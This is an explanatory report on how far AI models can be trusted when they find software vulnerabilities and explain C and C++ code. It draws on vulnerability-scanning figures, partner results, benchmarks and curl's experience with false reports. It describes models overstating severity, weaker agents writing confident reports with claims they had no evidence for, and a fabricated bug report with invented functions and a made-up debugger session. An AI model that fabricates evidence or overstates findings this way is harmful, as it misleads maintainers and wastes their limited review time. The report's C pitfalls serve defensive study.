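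Six outside security firms, with some help from Anthropic, assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. The reviewers tried to reproduce each flaw and then reassessed its severity. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) valid and agreed that 1,094 (62.4%) were high or critical. The other 493 valid findings were less serious than the model had rated them. A reader who trusted the model's claim that a flaw existed would therefore have been wrong about one time in ten, or more than one time in three if they also trusted its severity rating.

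"Valid" is also a broad category. Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) explains that the category includes bugs that someone had already reported, and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix because they fall outside the project's threat model or affect code that isn't typically reachable. Under curl's definitions, some of those would be ordinary bugs, not vulnerabilities. The choice of definition can matter a lot, as it did for curl's OSS-Scanner reports, most of which described real bugs that were not vulnerabilities.

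Published accounts disagree about how many projects Anthropic scanned. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* (2026) gives 281, while Anthropic's report gives more than 1,000. The smaller number comes from the dashboard's wording in May. Coopersmith quoted that wording on a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026). By then, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities across 281 projects, so 281 is the number of projects that received reports.

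### How reviewers came to see these findings

The 90.6% rate is weak evidence about the unreviewed candidates unless the reviewed ones resemble them. Echo, a software supply chain company cited by Help Net Security, doubts that the reviewed findings were a random sample. The published totals support that doubt. Outside firms had reviewed 1,900 findings of all severities by late May. The model must have rated about 92% of those high or critical, compared with 27% of all 23,019 candidates. Reviewers had therefore seen only about 150 of the 16,817 candidates that the model rated medium or low, less than 1%.

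This was deliberate, since Anthropic sends the findings that look most serious to reviewers first. That order makes sense when reviewing time is scarce, but it makes the reviewed findings a poor guide to the accuracy of the rest. Anthropic also does not explain how the 1,752 assessed findings were chosen from the 6,202. It still projects from them that the model had already found nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws, or 62.4% of the 6,202. If the 4,450 unassessed findings were confirmed at half that rate, the total would be about 2,480.

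The claim about a shortage of people doesn't depend on that projection. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high or critical bugs to maintainers by May 22, and that 75 of them had patches. Another 827 confirmed bugs were waiting to be reported. Several maintainers had told the company they were severely short of capacity, and some had asked it to slow down.

Later figures look better still:

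| | May 22 | August 26 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 5,008 | 6,376 |
| Judged valid | 1,726 | 4,576 | 6,009 |
| Share valid | 90.8% | 91.4% | 94.2% |

The August counts, from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026), make it hard to read the last row as progress. Between August and November, the number of reviewed findings grew by 1,368 but the number of valid ones grew by 1,433, which is possible only if Anthropic changed some earlier verdicts or its way of counting. The dashboard also pools findings from Mythos Preview, other Mythos-class models and other Claude models, so it gives no separate rate for models released since September 2026. Cornelißen (2026) also points out in *Glasswing* that the 94.2% covers only about 17% of the 37,966 candidates Anthropic had by then.

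Severity ratings have been much less accurate. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. These findings may well be better than average, since maintainers typically give a rating by publishing an advisory, and they have no reason to publish one for a report they reject.

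One of the downgraded flaws was in Temporal Server, which manages long-running tasks for other software. The model rated the flaw critical because an attacker could control tasks across the system's internal boundaries, known as namespaces. Help Net Security reports that Temporal's maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10 because the attacker would first need a namespace that already held a privileged internal credential. The model had apparently found a real defect but misjudged what an attacker needs to exploit it.

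### Cloudflare and other partners

The strongest comparison with people is second-hand. Anthropic reports that Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its own critical systems, 400 of them rated high or critical in severity, and that Cloudflare's team considered the false positive rate better than that of human testers. Anthropic gives no number for either rate.

Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company's own account, compares Mythos Preview with earlier models but not with human testers. Cloudflare's engineers saw fewer findings hedged with words like "possibly", clearer steps for reproducing a flaw, and less work in deciding whether to fix or dismiss it. This is good evidence that the tool is better than earlier models, but the comparison with human testers still depends on one sentence in Anthropic's report.

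Cloudflare's results also depend on much more than the model's first answer. About fifty agents run at once, each searching one part of the code for one class of attack, and they can compile and run test programs. Cloudflare tunes this stage to over-report so that it misses fewer flaws. A separate agent then rereads the code and tries to disprove each finding, and for flaws in shared libraries another agent checks whether an attacker's input can reach them. Even so, the engineers consistently saw more false positives in projects written in memory-unsafe languages such as C and C++. Someone who pastes a C function into a chat window has none of these later checks and should expect more errors than Cloudflare's team saw.

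Other partners had more mixed results. According to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), Palo Alto Networks had a false-positive rate of about 30% across its products. The rate fell as the company taught the model about the environment it was searching. Palo Alto was using two other models alongside Mythos, so the 30% can't be attributed to Mythos alone. XBOW, which also tested Mythos, found that it sometimes overstated a flaw's practical significance.

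*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, combines about fifteen benchmarks and puts Mythos roughly seven months ahead of trend at writing exploits. The gain in finding flaws was harder to establish. Across 21 notable organisations, published high and critical vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in usage credits, and older models given the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. Cloudflare's experience is consistent with this, since other models in its system found a fair number of the same bugs but tended to stop before showing that an attacker could exploit them.

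Epoch AI concludes that Mythos's advantage in this work is probably fewer false positives and better prioritisation. This is partly because it is good at writing exploits, and a working exploit shows that the flaw is real. This brings the optimistic view closer to the strict one. If a model is accurate because it tests its guesses before reporting them, its accuracy is no reason to trust an explanation it has not tested.

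### Fixed, withdrawn and duplicate findings

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, is the most persistent critic of these figures. He tracks Anthropic's ledger, a public list of findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 entries marked fixed, 419 withdrawn and about 1,654 marked as duplicates on November 2. Garrity argues that a 94.2% true positive rate is hard to reconcile with a ledger in which far more findings are withdrawn or duplicated than fixed.

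The duplicates don't support that argument, because a duplicate is not a false positive. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that Anthropic later recognised as the same bug as another of its own, so both reports may be accurate. Garrity treats the growing number of duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the bugs first, but Anthropic handles those cases separately. Duplicates do weaken the count of flaws, since two accurate reports of one bug leave only one flaw to fix, and reviewers may have spent time on both.

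Withdrawn entries are more ambiguous because Anthropic withdraws an entry if it retracts the finding, learns that the issue was already known, or creates a replacement entry when the details are edited. Even if all 419 withdrawn entries were false, they would make up 5.7% of the ledger's 7,349 entries, which is no higher than the error rate Anthropic already reports.

The number of fixes also depends on the source. As Cornelißen explains, 217 is the number of ledger entries with the status "fixed", while the dashboard counts 629 findings for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they replied to the report. The higher figure is still only 12% of the 5,087 findings reported. Such a low share could mean either that maintainers are overwhelmed by true reports or that many of the reports describe bugs that hardly matter, so patch counts can't settle the dispute. Maintainers'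 verdicts on a random sample of all the candidates could settle it, but Anthropic has not published such a sample.

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, calls the data "fishy" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* because so few of the flaws have patches and Anthropic withholds the details. Anthropic has good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, and it partly addresses the complaint by publishing a hash, a digital fingerprint, for each finding in the ledger. When the details come out, anyone can check that they match what the company recorded earlier. But a false finding would also match, because the hash shows only that the record hasn't changed.

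### Who does the reviewing

The dashboard shows a backlog of confirmed findings as well as unreviewed candidates. By November 2, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 had reached maintainers by that route. Some of the others may be duplicates or withdrawn, but Anthropic says many confirmed bugs remain unreported for lack of capacity. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company as limited by human capacity to validate findings.

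Anthropic has responded to the shortage of human review by letting some reports skip it. Its *OSS Scanner* (2026) offers projects that sign up a "fast track" of reports straight from the model. Of the 5,087 findings reported by November, 3,225 went to maintainers without independent review, with a warning on the dashboard that these may contain false positives. The maintainers who enrolled agreed to this, and they may judge a report faster than an outside firm can because they know their own code. But the fast track moves the checking to maintainers, who were already short of time, without reducing the total amount.

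### Nine models against human reverse engineers

Human review can be the scarce resource only if models understand programs about as well as human reviewers do. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) tested this in October on two small compiled programs that 48 people had analysed in an earlier study. One, called RPC, uses a custom network protocol and has a password that an attacker can predict from the time. The other, Secrets, stores encrypted files and lets an attacker read files outside its intended folder.

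Nine models analysed each program five times. Like the human participants, they could read the code with IDA Pro, a standard reverse engineering tool, but could not run it. Another model, GPT-5.1, checked each write-up for seven facts about the program, giving one point for each. It agreed with the consensus of three human annotators on 94.5% of 200 sampled judgements. The table gives average scores out of seven for selected groups.

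| | RPC | Secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Ten top-ranked humans | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Middle 28 humans | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |

The ten top-ranked humans were those who earned the most points per unit of time on each program, though the comparison with the models uses points alone. The study asks whether the data can rule out a model being a full point or more worse than this group. With

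*D* = (model's average score) − (top humans' average score),

that means rejecting the possibility that *D* ≤ −1. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 passed on both programs, and none of the other six did. The three were also much faster, averaging about 10 minutes on RPC compared with 75 for the top humans, and 11 minutes on Secrets compared with 47.

These results are impressive, but they measure how much a model understood, not how far a reader can trust each sentence of its write-up. The scoring method, as Doria and colleagues describe it, deducts nothing for false statements, so a write-up with all seven facts and three invented ones would score a perfect seven. In 12 of the 17 runs that scored zero, the agent made at most two useful tool calls and then produced a full write-up with claims it had no evidence for. All 12 came from weaker, open-weight models, which anyone can download.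 The study does not report how many false claims the three best models made.

The test programs were also small, and their source code was public before some of the models finished training, so the models may have seen it. Real programs can be too large for a model to read at once. Of 1,000 Windows applications, 39.1% were too long, even in decompiled form, for a model with a limit of a million tokens (fragments of text). The successful agents also reread code less often than the top humans on RPC, where a median of 8% of the agents' function views were repeat views, compared with 86% for the humans. The agents succeeded on these programs without much rereading, but an agent that seldom rereads code has fewer chances to notice an early misreading.

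### Where the three views part

All three views accept that a model's report can be false. They disagree about how often this happens with current models, who notices, and what a check costs. These disagreements come down to eight questions:

1. Do current models still misread C and C++? A low error rate would favour the optimistic view, at least for questions that the code alone can answer.
2. Do they invent what libraries guarantee, or does access to the documentation and source prevent this?
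3. Can they tell whether an attacker can reach a flaw? Cloudflare gives this question to a separate agent, because models answer it better on its own.
4. When a bug is real, how often is the claim about its security significance wrong? The gap between 90.6% and 62.4% suggests that many of the remaining errors are of this kind.
5. Does expertise protect the reader? Filtering by hand, as Heelan did, works only if the expert recognises a false explanation.
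6. Do experts check less once a model is usually right? If they do, higher accuracy could make each remaining error more likely to get through.
7. How often is a model wrong when it reports no bug? The Glasswing rates cannot answer this, because they cover only the flaws that a model claimed to find.
8. Which checks settle which claims, and are they cheap enough to run on every report? The strict view needs them to be affordable, and the filtering view needs them to catch nearly all the false reports.

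## Do models misread C and C++?

Large models make mistakes about C even though the C and C++ standards are public and the models have trained on a great deal of code. Such mistakes ought to be the rarest kind of wrong explanation. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on C programs of fewer than 400 lines, and the best one overall missed about one memory-safety violation in seven. Most of the mistakes that researchers have catalogued come from overlooking a check or misapplying a rule, and fewer seem to come from gaps in knowledge of the rules.

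### Rules that decide whether memory is safe

Many lines of C and C++ do something other than what they suggest at a glance. Some common cases:

| Code | Plausible misreading | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| `p + 16`, where `p` points to 4-byte integers | The address moves 16 bytes. | It moves 64 bytes, because C scales the step by the size of the type. |
| `sizeof(buf)` inside `void f(char buf[64])` | The result is 64. | The result is 8 on a 64-bit machine, because C treats an array parameter as a pointer. |
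| `auto it = v.begin(); v.push_back(x);` (C++) | `it` still marks the first element. | `push_back` may move the elements to a larger block and release the old one, where `it` still points. |
| `std::string_view s = name();`, where `name` returns a new string (C++) | `s` keeps the text. | The string's lifetime ends with the statement, and `s` then points to dead memory. |
| `assert(len <= 64);` | The program rejects longer lengths. | Many release builds define the macro `NDEBUG`, which removes the check. |
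| A function locks a list before changing it. | The list is safe from other threads. | It is safe only if every function that uses the list takes the same lock. |

The `push_back` case is called *iterator invalidation*. An iterator marks a position in a C++ container, and some operations on the container make old iterators unusable.

A reader can't tell from the function alone whether the assertion runs or whether the lock protects the list. The first depends on the build options, and the second depends on every other function that touches the list. In the Linux sound flaw that Claude 3 Opus got wrong, only one of the two routes to the data took the lock.

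Signed overflow is harder still, because the compiler may remove code that the reader can see. Suppose `offset` is a signed integer and a programmer writes this check:

```c
if (offset + 100 < offset)
    return -1;   /* meant to catch overflow */
```

The sum can be smaller than `offset` only if the addition overflows. Signed overflow is undefined behaviour, so the compiler may treat the condition as always false and delete the check. The `-fwrapv` option in GCC and Clang makes signed integers wrap around, so the check works. A model's explanation that "this line rejects offsets that overflow" describes what the programmer intended, which may not match the compiled program.

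Compilers can delete other kinds of checks for the same reason. In 2009, developers found that GCC had dropped a null check from a Linux network driver because the code had already dereferenced the pointer before checking it. The kernel's developers now build with an option that keeps such checks.

### A negative length that passes the limit

In the next example, `buf` has room for 64 bytes and the sender of the packet chooses the length.

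```c
int len = read_length(packet);
if (len > 64)
    return -1;
memcpy(buf, packet->data, len);
```

A model might explain that the check bounds the copy to 64 bytes. That is false if the sender chooses −1:

1. The program compares two signed integers. Since −1 is not greater than 64, it carries on.
2. `memcpy` takes its length as a `size_t`, an unsigned type that is 64 bits wide on a 64-bit machine. C converts a negative number to that type by adding 2<sup>64</sup>, which gives −1 + 2<sup>64</sup> = 18,446,744,073,709,551,615.
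3. `memcpy` tries to copy that many bytes. It will normally crash, but it may first overwrite whatever lies beyond the buffer.

Changing the check to `len > sizeof(buf)`, where `buf` is a local array, makes the program reject −1. The result of `sizeof` is a `size_t`, and C converts the signed `len` to that type before comparing them, so −1 becomes the enormous number before the comparison instead of after it and exceeds the limit. The two versions look interchangeable. To explain either one correctly, a model has to identify the type on each side of the comparison, and `len` may be declared in another file.

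### A product that does not wrap at 16 bits

The second example computes the size of an image from two 16-bit unsigned values.

```c
uint16_t width = 65535, height = 65535;
size_t bytes = width * height;
```

A model might explain that the product wraps at 16 bits, because both variables are 16-bit unsigned integers and unsigned integers wrap. But C first converts integers narrower than `int` to `int`, a step called *integer promotion*. On ordinary computers and phones an `int` has 32 bits and holds at most 2,147,483,647. The product is

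65,535 × 65,535 = 4,294,836,225,

so it overflows a signed type, although the programmer declared only unsigned ones. The behaviour is undefined.

A researcher who believed this mistake would look for the wrong bug. If the product wrapped at 16 bits, it would be 1, and the program would overfill a one-byte buffer. If the compiler keeps only the low 32 bits, the product is −131,071, which becomes 18,446,744,073,709,420,545 as a `size_t`, and an allocation of that size fails. The standard permits other results too. Writing `(uint32_t)width * height` avoids the problem because the product fits in 32 unsigned bits.

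The "wrong" explanation is correct on some small microcontrollers, where an `int` has only 16 bits, so C leaves the two values unsigned and the product wraps to 1. The correct explanation therefore depends on the target machine as well as the promotion rule.

### What early readers found in the explanations

*Can Large Language Models Identify And Reason About Security Vulnerabilities?* (Ullah, Han and colleagues, December 2023) reports tests of eight models on 228 code scenarios in C and Python. The team wrote 48 of the scenarios by hand, took 30 from real vulnerabilities and made the other 150 by editing code.

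One scenario is a C function that replaces every ampersand with a five-character code. It rejects inputs of 32 characters or more and reserves 4 × 32 + 1 = 129 bytes for the output, but 31 ampersands need 31 × 5 + 1 = 156. A version of Google's PaLM 2 at first correctly called the function unsafe but gave the wrong reason, that nothing limited the input's length. When the researchers repeated the question, the model called the function safe in its fifth answer.

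Steenhoek, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *To Err is Machine*, gave 14 models 772 functions from real C and C++ projects, half of them vulnerable and half repaired. The best model averaged 54.5% accuracy across the two halves, where guessing would give 50%. Three of the researchers then read 300 explanations of "vulnerable" verdicts. They found no error in 44% of them. For the rest, they recorded which operations the models had misread:

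| Operation explained | Misread | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds or null check | 80 of 159 | 50% |
| String operation | 3 of 29 | 10% |
| Arithmetic | 8 of 96 | 8% |
| Pointer operation | 9 of 147 | 6% |
| Allocation or release | 4 of 81 | 5% |
| Array index | 1 of 60 | 2% |

The researchers also counted 28 faulty or contradictory inferences and 15 hallucinations. Even these older models usually read arithmetic and pointers correctly. Their main weakness was overlooking or misunderstanding the `if` statement that made the code safe. The 50% is probably too high as a general rate, because the researchers read only "vulnerable" answers, and a model that noticed the check would more often have answered "not vulnerable".

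At least one of the arithmetic errors attributed to GPT-4 is doubtful. The researchers marked as wrong its warning that a size calculation in a colour-management library could overflow 32 bits. The code multiplies two numbers of up to 32,767 by the size of a pointer. With 4-byte pointers, the largest product is 4,294,705,156, which just fits in 32 bits. The study's own calculation uses 8-byte pointers, and the largest product is then 8,589,410,312, which overflows. GPT-4 may well have been right about the arithmetic, although that alone wouldn't make the code exploitable. Human readers can also misread C, so any error rate based on their judgement includes some of their own mistakes.

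### Scores in 2026

Bayer and colleagues avoided that problem by taking 500 tasks from a competition for formal verification tools, which had already established the correct answers. In each task, the model must decide whether a C program has a particular property, such as freedom from signed overflow. The prompt defines the property and gives the widths of the target machine's integers and pointers. Half the programs violate the property. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best overall score of the 14 models. The table gives its percentage of correct answers.

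| Property | Programs that have it | Programs that violate it | Violations in programs over 100 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | 100 | 85.5 | 72.5 |
| No signed overflow | 93.5 | 100 | 100 |
| No data races | 99.5 | 96.5 | 93.8 |
| Never calls the error function | 100 | 89.0 | 80.0 |
| Always terminates | 98.5 | 89.0 | 70.0 |
| All five | 98.3 | 92.0 | 82.8 |

A *data race* occurs when two threads use the same memory at once, at least one of them writes to it, and nothing coordinates them.

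Opus 4.7 found every signed overflow in all four runs. This is good evidence that it can apply the rule in the image-size example, at least when the prompt states the rule and asks about nothing else. Its few errors on overflow were false alarms. On memory safety, it never raised a false alarm but missed 14.5% of the violations, and 27.5% of those in the longer programs. The figures for longer programs come from about ten programs per property, so one program can change them by ten points.

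Other models did much worse. Qwen3-Coder-30B recognised 97.5% of the programs that had the property but found only 38.7% of the violations. A high score on safe code means little by itself, because a model that always answered "no problem" would score 100% on safe code and 0% on violations.

These scores may understate how well models do in normal use, since Bayer and colleagues ran the main comparison without the extended reasoning that many models can do before answering. Turning it on raised Qwen3-32B's detection of violations from 56.9% to 77.8%. It didn't help the smaller Qwen3-8B, and DeepSeek R1, which always reasons first, did no better than DeepSeek V3.2. The scores are probably too high in another respect, because every program fits in one file and half have fewer than 57 lines. In the Carnegie Mellon test, which used extracts of real code, GPT-5.5 classified only 60% of the functions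 correctly. The two tests differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but a good score on short, complete programs doesn't carry over to fragments of large ones.

Evidence on the newest models is limited. Opus 4.7 is the most recent model in these tests of C semantics, and none of the tests isolates C++ lifetimes, iterator invalidation or checks that the compiler deletes. Some older tests are also no longer useful. Bayer and colleagues describe CoRe, a benchmark of static-analysis questions about C, Java and Python, as close to saturation, meaning models already answer nearly all of its questions correctly.

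### Knowing a rule and applying it

The errors in the verification test mostly look like cases where the model knew the rule but lost track of it. Being told the rule would help a model that didn't know it, but a model that loses track needs other help, such as shorter extracts or a way to run the code. The models wrongly accepted 1,069 violations in one run, and Claude Opus 4.7 sorted these errors by cause. In 44%, the model never considered the input or path that triggers the violation. In 27%, it found the problem and then dismissed it. Another 19% came from faulty reasoning about the code, and most of the rest came from confusing "can terminate" with "must terminate".

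Devstral 2, a coding model from Mistral, dismissed an out-of-bounds write in a program that sets 41 bytes to zero in a 40-byte structure. The model calculated both sizes correctly, but called the extra byte "acceptable" because it would land elsewhere on the stack and probably not cause a crash. It described C's memory layout correctly, but it answered whether the program would crash, when the prompt had asked whether it stayed within bounds. A researcher who read only the conclusion would have missed the bug.

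These percentages mostly describe weaker models. Opus 4.7 made only about 20 of the 1,069 errors, so its mistakes could have quite different causes. It was also the judge, and Bayer and colleagues reviewed only some of the answers by hand.

Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*. They wrote formal rules for a tiny version of C and first checked whether models could match each rule to its English description. Most of the 11 models did so almost perfectly. The researchers then asked for a full execution trace, which lists every rule the program uses and every change to its variables. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got at most 35% of the traces right, even though the median program was only 19 lines long.

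That score is less damning than it sounds, because one slip spoils a whole trace. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it gets all *n* steps right with probability

*p*<sup>*n*</sup>.

The median program takes 20 steps, so a model that gets each step right 95% of the time would score about as well as Gemini did (0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.36). Small lapses in applying known rules are enough to explain the result.

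Models did much better when asked only for the final values of the variables. The table gives the percentage of programs they got right without seeing the formal rules.

| Programs | Median lines | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted by people | 19 | 100 | 93 |
| Translated by a model | 106 | 94 | 91 |
| Generated at random | 794 | 57 | 73 |

The random programs are both longer and more deeply nested, so length alone may not explain the drop. The translated programs have a median of 180 steps. A model that got each step right 95% of the time would trace that many steps without error about once in 10,000 attempts, yet both models predicted over 90% of the final values correctly. They probably don't need a faultless trace to reach the right result. If so, a step-by-step explanation can contain errors even when its conclusion is right, as in the correct verdicts that Lu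 and colleagues found gave the wrong cause.

Examples of rules being applied seem to help a model read C, while more C code alone does not. Bayer and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 3,208 records from Soteria, a tool that follows a program's paths for all possible inputs at once. Without extended reasoning, the model's detection of violations rose from 49.4% to 56.7%. Training on the same C files without the records lowered it to 40.2%. With both the records and extended reasoning, it reached 67.3%.

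Some errors do come from missing knowledge. In an earlier set of 179 short tasks, Bayer and colleagues saw models get the memory layout or the standard library wrong, fail at basic arithmetic, and mistake compiler warnings for run-time errors. They don't report how often each kind of error occurred. The tiny language used by Thimmaiah and colleagues has only simple statements, so a perfect score on its rules wouldn't show that a model knows about integer promotion.

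### Renamed variables and other harmless edits

A model that follows what the code does shouldn't change its answer when someone renames a variable. Ullah and colleagues renamed functions and variables, sometimes misleadingly, such as by putting "vulnerable" in the name of a safe function. Even the most advanced models of the time could then answer wrongly in 26% of cases. Adding library functions, such as a harmless call to `strcpy`, led to wrong answers in 17% of cases. One of the harder edits used a macro to make the name of a safe function stand for an unsafe one. Unlike renaming, this changes what the code does, and a reader who trusts the familiar name will miss it.

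*SecureMind* (Wang, Jacob and colleagues, 2025) later tested ten models, seven of them reasoning models, using 14 kinds of edit. Small changes could still make the models miss flaws or raise false alarms.

Lu and colleagues measured how editing code affects models' explanations as well as their verdicts. They took 100 artificial test programs, removed comments and names that gave away the answer, and applied edits such as renaming variables and inserting code that never runs. They scored the models on a 100-point scale that credits finding a flaw only if the model also names the right cause. The average score fell by 26.7 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 69 to 23 and Grok-4 from 69 to 24.

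Prompts that named the suspected type of flaw helped considerably. Gemini then fell only from 96 to 80 and Grok-4 only from 93 to 73, while Claude Sonnet 4 improved from 51 to 58. Claude's answers also mentioned that someone had altered the code.

These drops don't prove that the models were only matching names. The test programs come from a public collection, so models may have remembered the originals, and the inserted code makes each program longer. Either could lower the score of a model that understands C reasonably well. Renaming still gives researchers an easy way to check for a warning sign. If a model's verdict changes when `safe_copy` becomes `f1`, the verdict depended partly on the name.

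Thimmaiah and colleagues changed the meaning of familiar symbols, making `+` subtract and `-` add, and stated the new rules in full in the prompt. On the short programs, GPT-5-mini's score fell from about 100% to 79%, and that of the open model QwQ-32B fell from 98% to 7% under one version of the rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed above 95%, so not every model has this weakness. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) reports the same reliance on the usual rules among open-source models. Real C code doesn't swap plus and minus, but C++ lets programmers redefine operators for their own types, and macros can redefine almost any name.

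### Facts missing from the extract

Some apparent misreadings are reasonable guesses about code the model never saw. *When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a function that assigns a structure's field `a` to a pointer, sets the whole structure to zero, and returns the first value at the saved address. If `a` is an array inside the structure, the function returns zero. If `a` is a pointer to memory elsewhere, clearing the structure erases `a` but not that memory, so the function returns whatever the memory holds. Both answers follow the rules of C, and a model can't tell which is right without the structure's definition.

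The same study examines an AI-generated report to curl about a call to `strcpy`. The report warned of an overflow if the code didn't check the length properly. The function encodes 16 random bytes as 24 characters of text and copies them into `keyval`, a 40-byte array. Just before the copy, an `if` statement returns an error unless the length is smaller than `sizeof(keyval)`, which is 40 because `keyval` is a local array and not a parameter. Release builds omit a debugging assertion that makes the same comparison, but they keep the `if`. One of curl's developers asked why the existing check wasn't enough.

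The overflow is possible only if the encoding function returns text longer than the length it reports. Liu and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to test how many false reports depend on assumptions like this. They took 12 false reports from curl's public collection and gave the model each claim with only the function concerned. The model had to write the missing code, within reason, so that the claimed bug occurred when the program ran. It failed for eight reports and succeeded for the other four only with surrounding code that curl's developers would consider unrealistic, such as a second thread where curl uses only one, or a negative time value. When the researchers added the relevant facts by hand, the model found no way to produce any of the 12 bugs. It did trigger 43 of 50 real vulnerabilities when given only the function and a description.

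Liu and colleagues conclude that many false reports come from incomplete prompts rather than bad reasoning. Their experiment supports this for the four reports that the added facts resolved. In the `strcpy` case, however, GPT-5.4 found no overflow even without those facts, so whatever produced the original report probably misread a visible check. The researchers also knew the developers' verdicts when they chose which facts to add. But someone investigating a new claim has to work out whether the missing fact is a type, a build option or a limit on the number of threads.

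## Do models invent what libraries guarantee?

The missing fact is often what a library function does. C programs call library functions constantly, but researchers rarely paste in the source code of those functions, so the model has to recall how each one behaves. This behaviour is the function's *contract*, which covers what the caller must ensure before the call and what the function guarantees in return.

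A model can cite a function that doesn't exist, describe a real function's contract incorrectly, or state a contract that holds only for another version or platform. A text search can expose an invented function, but a false contract is harder to notice because the function exists, the code compiles, and the explanation reads like documentation.

### Promises that affect security

The promises that matter most for security concern the following:

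| Promise | Example |
|---|---|
| String termination | `readlink` copies a path into a buffer without adding a final zero byte. |
| Meaning of the return value | `read` may return fewer bytes than the caller asked for. |
| Behaviour on failure | If `realloc` fails, it returns NULL and leaves the old block allocated. |
| Ownership of memory | The caller must free the string from `strdup` but must not free the one from `getenv`. |
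| Thread safety | `strtok` may keep its position in memory that all threads share. |
| Who holds the lock | With several threads, `getc_unlocked` is safe only while the caller holds the file's lock. |

The C compiler enforces none of these, so code that breaks one usually compiles and may pass its tests.

### The length that `snprintf` returns

`snprintf` formats text into a buffer and never writes more than the size it receives. Its return value is the length the full text would have had, not the length it wrote. In this example, `name` holds 100 characters:

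```c
char reply[16];
int n = snprintf(reply, sizeof(reply), "%s", name);
send(sock, reply, n, 0);
```

1. `snprintf` writes 15 characters and a final zero byte, which fills the buffer.
2. It returns 100.
3. `send` reads 100 bytes from a 16-byte array, so it reads 100 − 16 = 84 bytes past the end and sends them to whoever is on the other side of the connection.

The Linux kernel has a similar function, `scnprintf`, that returns the number of characters it wrote, here 15. Code that used it in the same way would send 15 bytes and leak nothing. A model that confuses the return value of `snprintf` with that of `scnprintf` will therefore label the leaking code safe. A model that makes the opposite mistake will report a flaw in kernel code that has none.

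The same misunderstanding can lead to an out-of-bounds write. Programmers often build a string in pieces with `pos += snprintf(buf + pos, size - pos, ...)`. If `size` is 16 and the first piece has 100 characters, `pos` becomes 100. With unsigned 64-bit values, `size - pos` is 2<sup>64</sup> − 84. The next call starts writing 84 bytes past the end of the buffer, with practically no limit on length, unless the library rejects such a large size, as the Linux kernel's `snprintf` does.

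Some versions of `snprintf` behave differently from the standard one. Early releases of the GNU C library returned −1 when the text did not fit. Microsoft's `_snprintf` also returns a negative number in that case and leaves out the final zero byte. The claim that `snprintf` may leave a string unterminated is therefore false for the standard function but true for `_snprintf`. Some old Windows programs use a macro to replace `snprintf` with `_snprintf`, so a model given only the call can't determine which contract applies.

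### Functions and crashes that never existed

The curl project received some of the best-documented reports of invented vulnerabilities. Stenberg's *The I in LLM stands for intelligence* describes a report from December 28, 2023 about a buffer overflow in curl's WebSocket code. The report was in good English and proposed a fix. Within 19 minutes, Stenberg had read the code three times without finding the overflow. The reporter answered follow-up questions with more inventions, and Stenberg closed the report that afternoon.

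Later reports also included invented evidence. Stenberg examines one in the slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). The function it identifies as faulty does not exist, and the crash it describes does not happen. A person or a model made up the session in the debugger gdb, including the processor register values it shows.

The slides don't identify the report, but the description fits one that curl received on May 4, 2025. *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit* (evilginx, 2025) claims that a malicious server can corrupt curl's memory by making two streams of data depend on each other. It tells the reader to stop the debugger at `ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame`. Under "Expected Output", it shows a crash in that function and says that register r15 will contain `0x4141414141414141`, eight letter As, a common filler in exploit demonstrations. Slashdot's *Curl Battles Wave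 of AI-Generated False Vulnerability Reports* confirms that the report cited non-existent functions.

The invented name is plausible because ngtcp2 is a real library that curl can use for QUIC, the transport protocol underneath HTTP/3. But ngtcp2 leaves HTTP/3 itself to a companion library called nghttp3. The attack also relies on dependencies between streams, which the finished HTTP/3 standard does not have. HTTP/2 originally let one stream depend on another, with a weight of up to 256, and the report's code sets the weight to 256, so a reader who knew HTTP/2 well might find the attack convincing.

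*Open Source Security in spite of AI* (Stenberg, 2026), from February, estimated that 30 to 70% of submissions were AI slop, meaning worthless machine-written text, though the exact rate was hard to assess. Stenberg says such reports have been "practically gone" from curl since that spring, but they have not disappeared everywhere, since the fabricated SQLite entries came in July.

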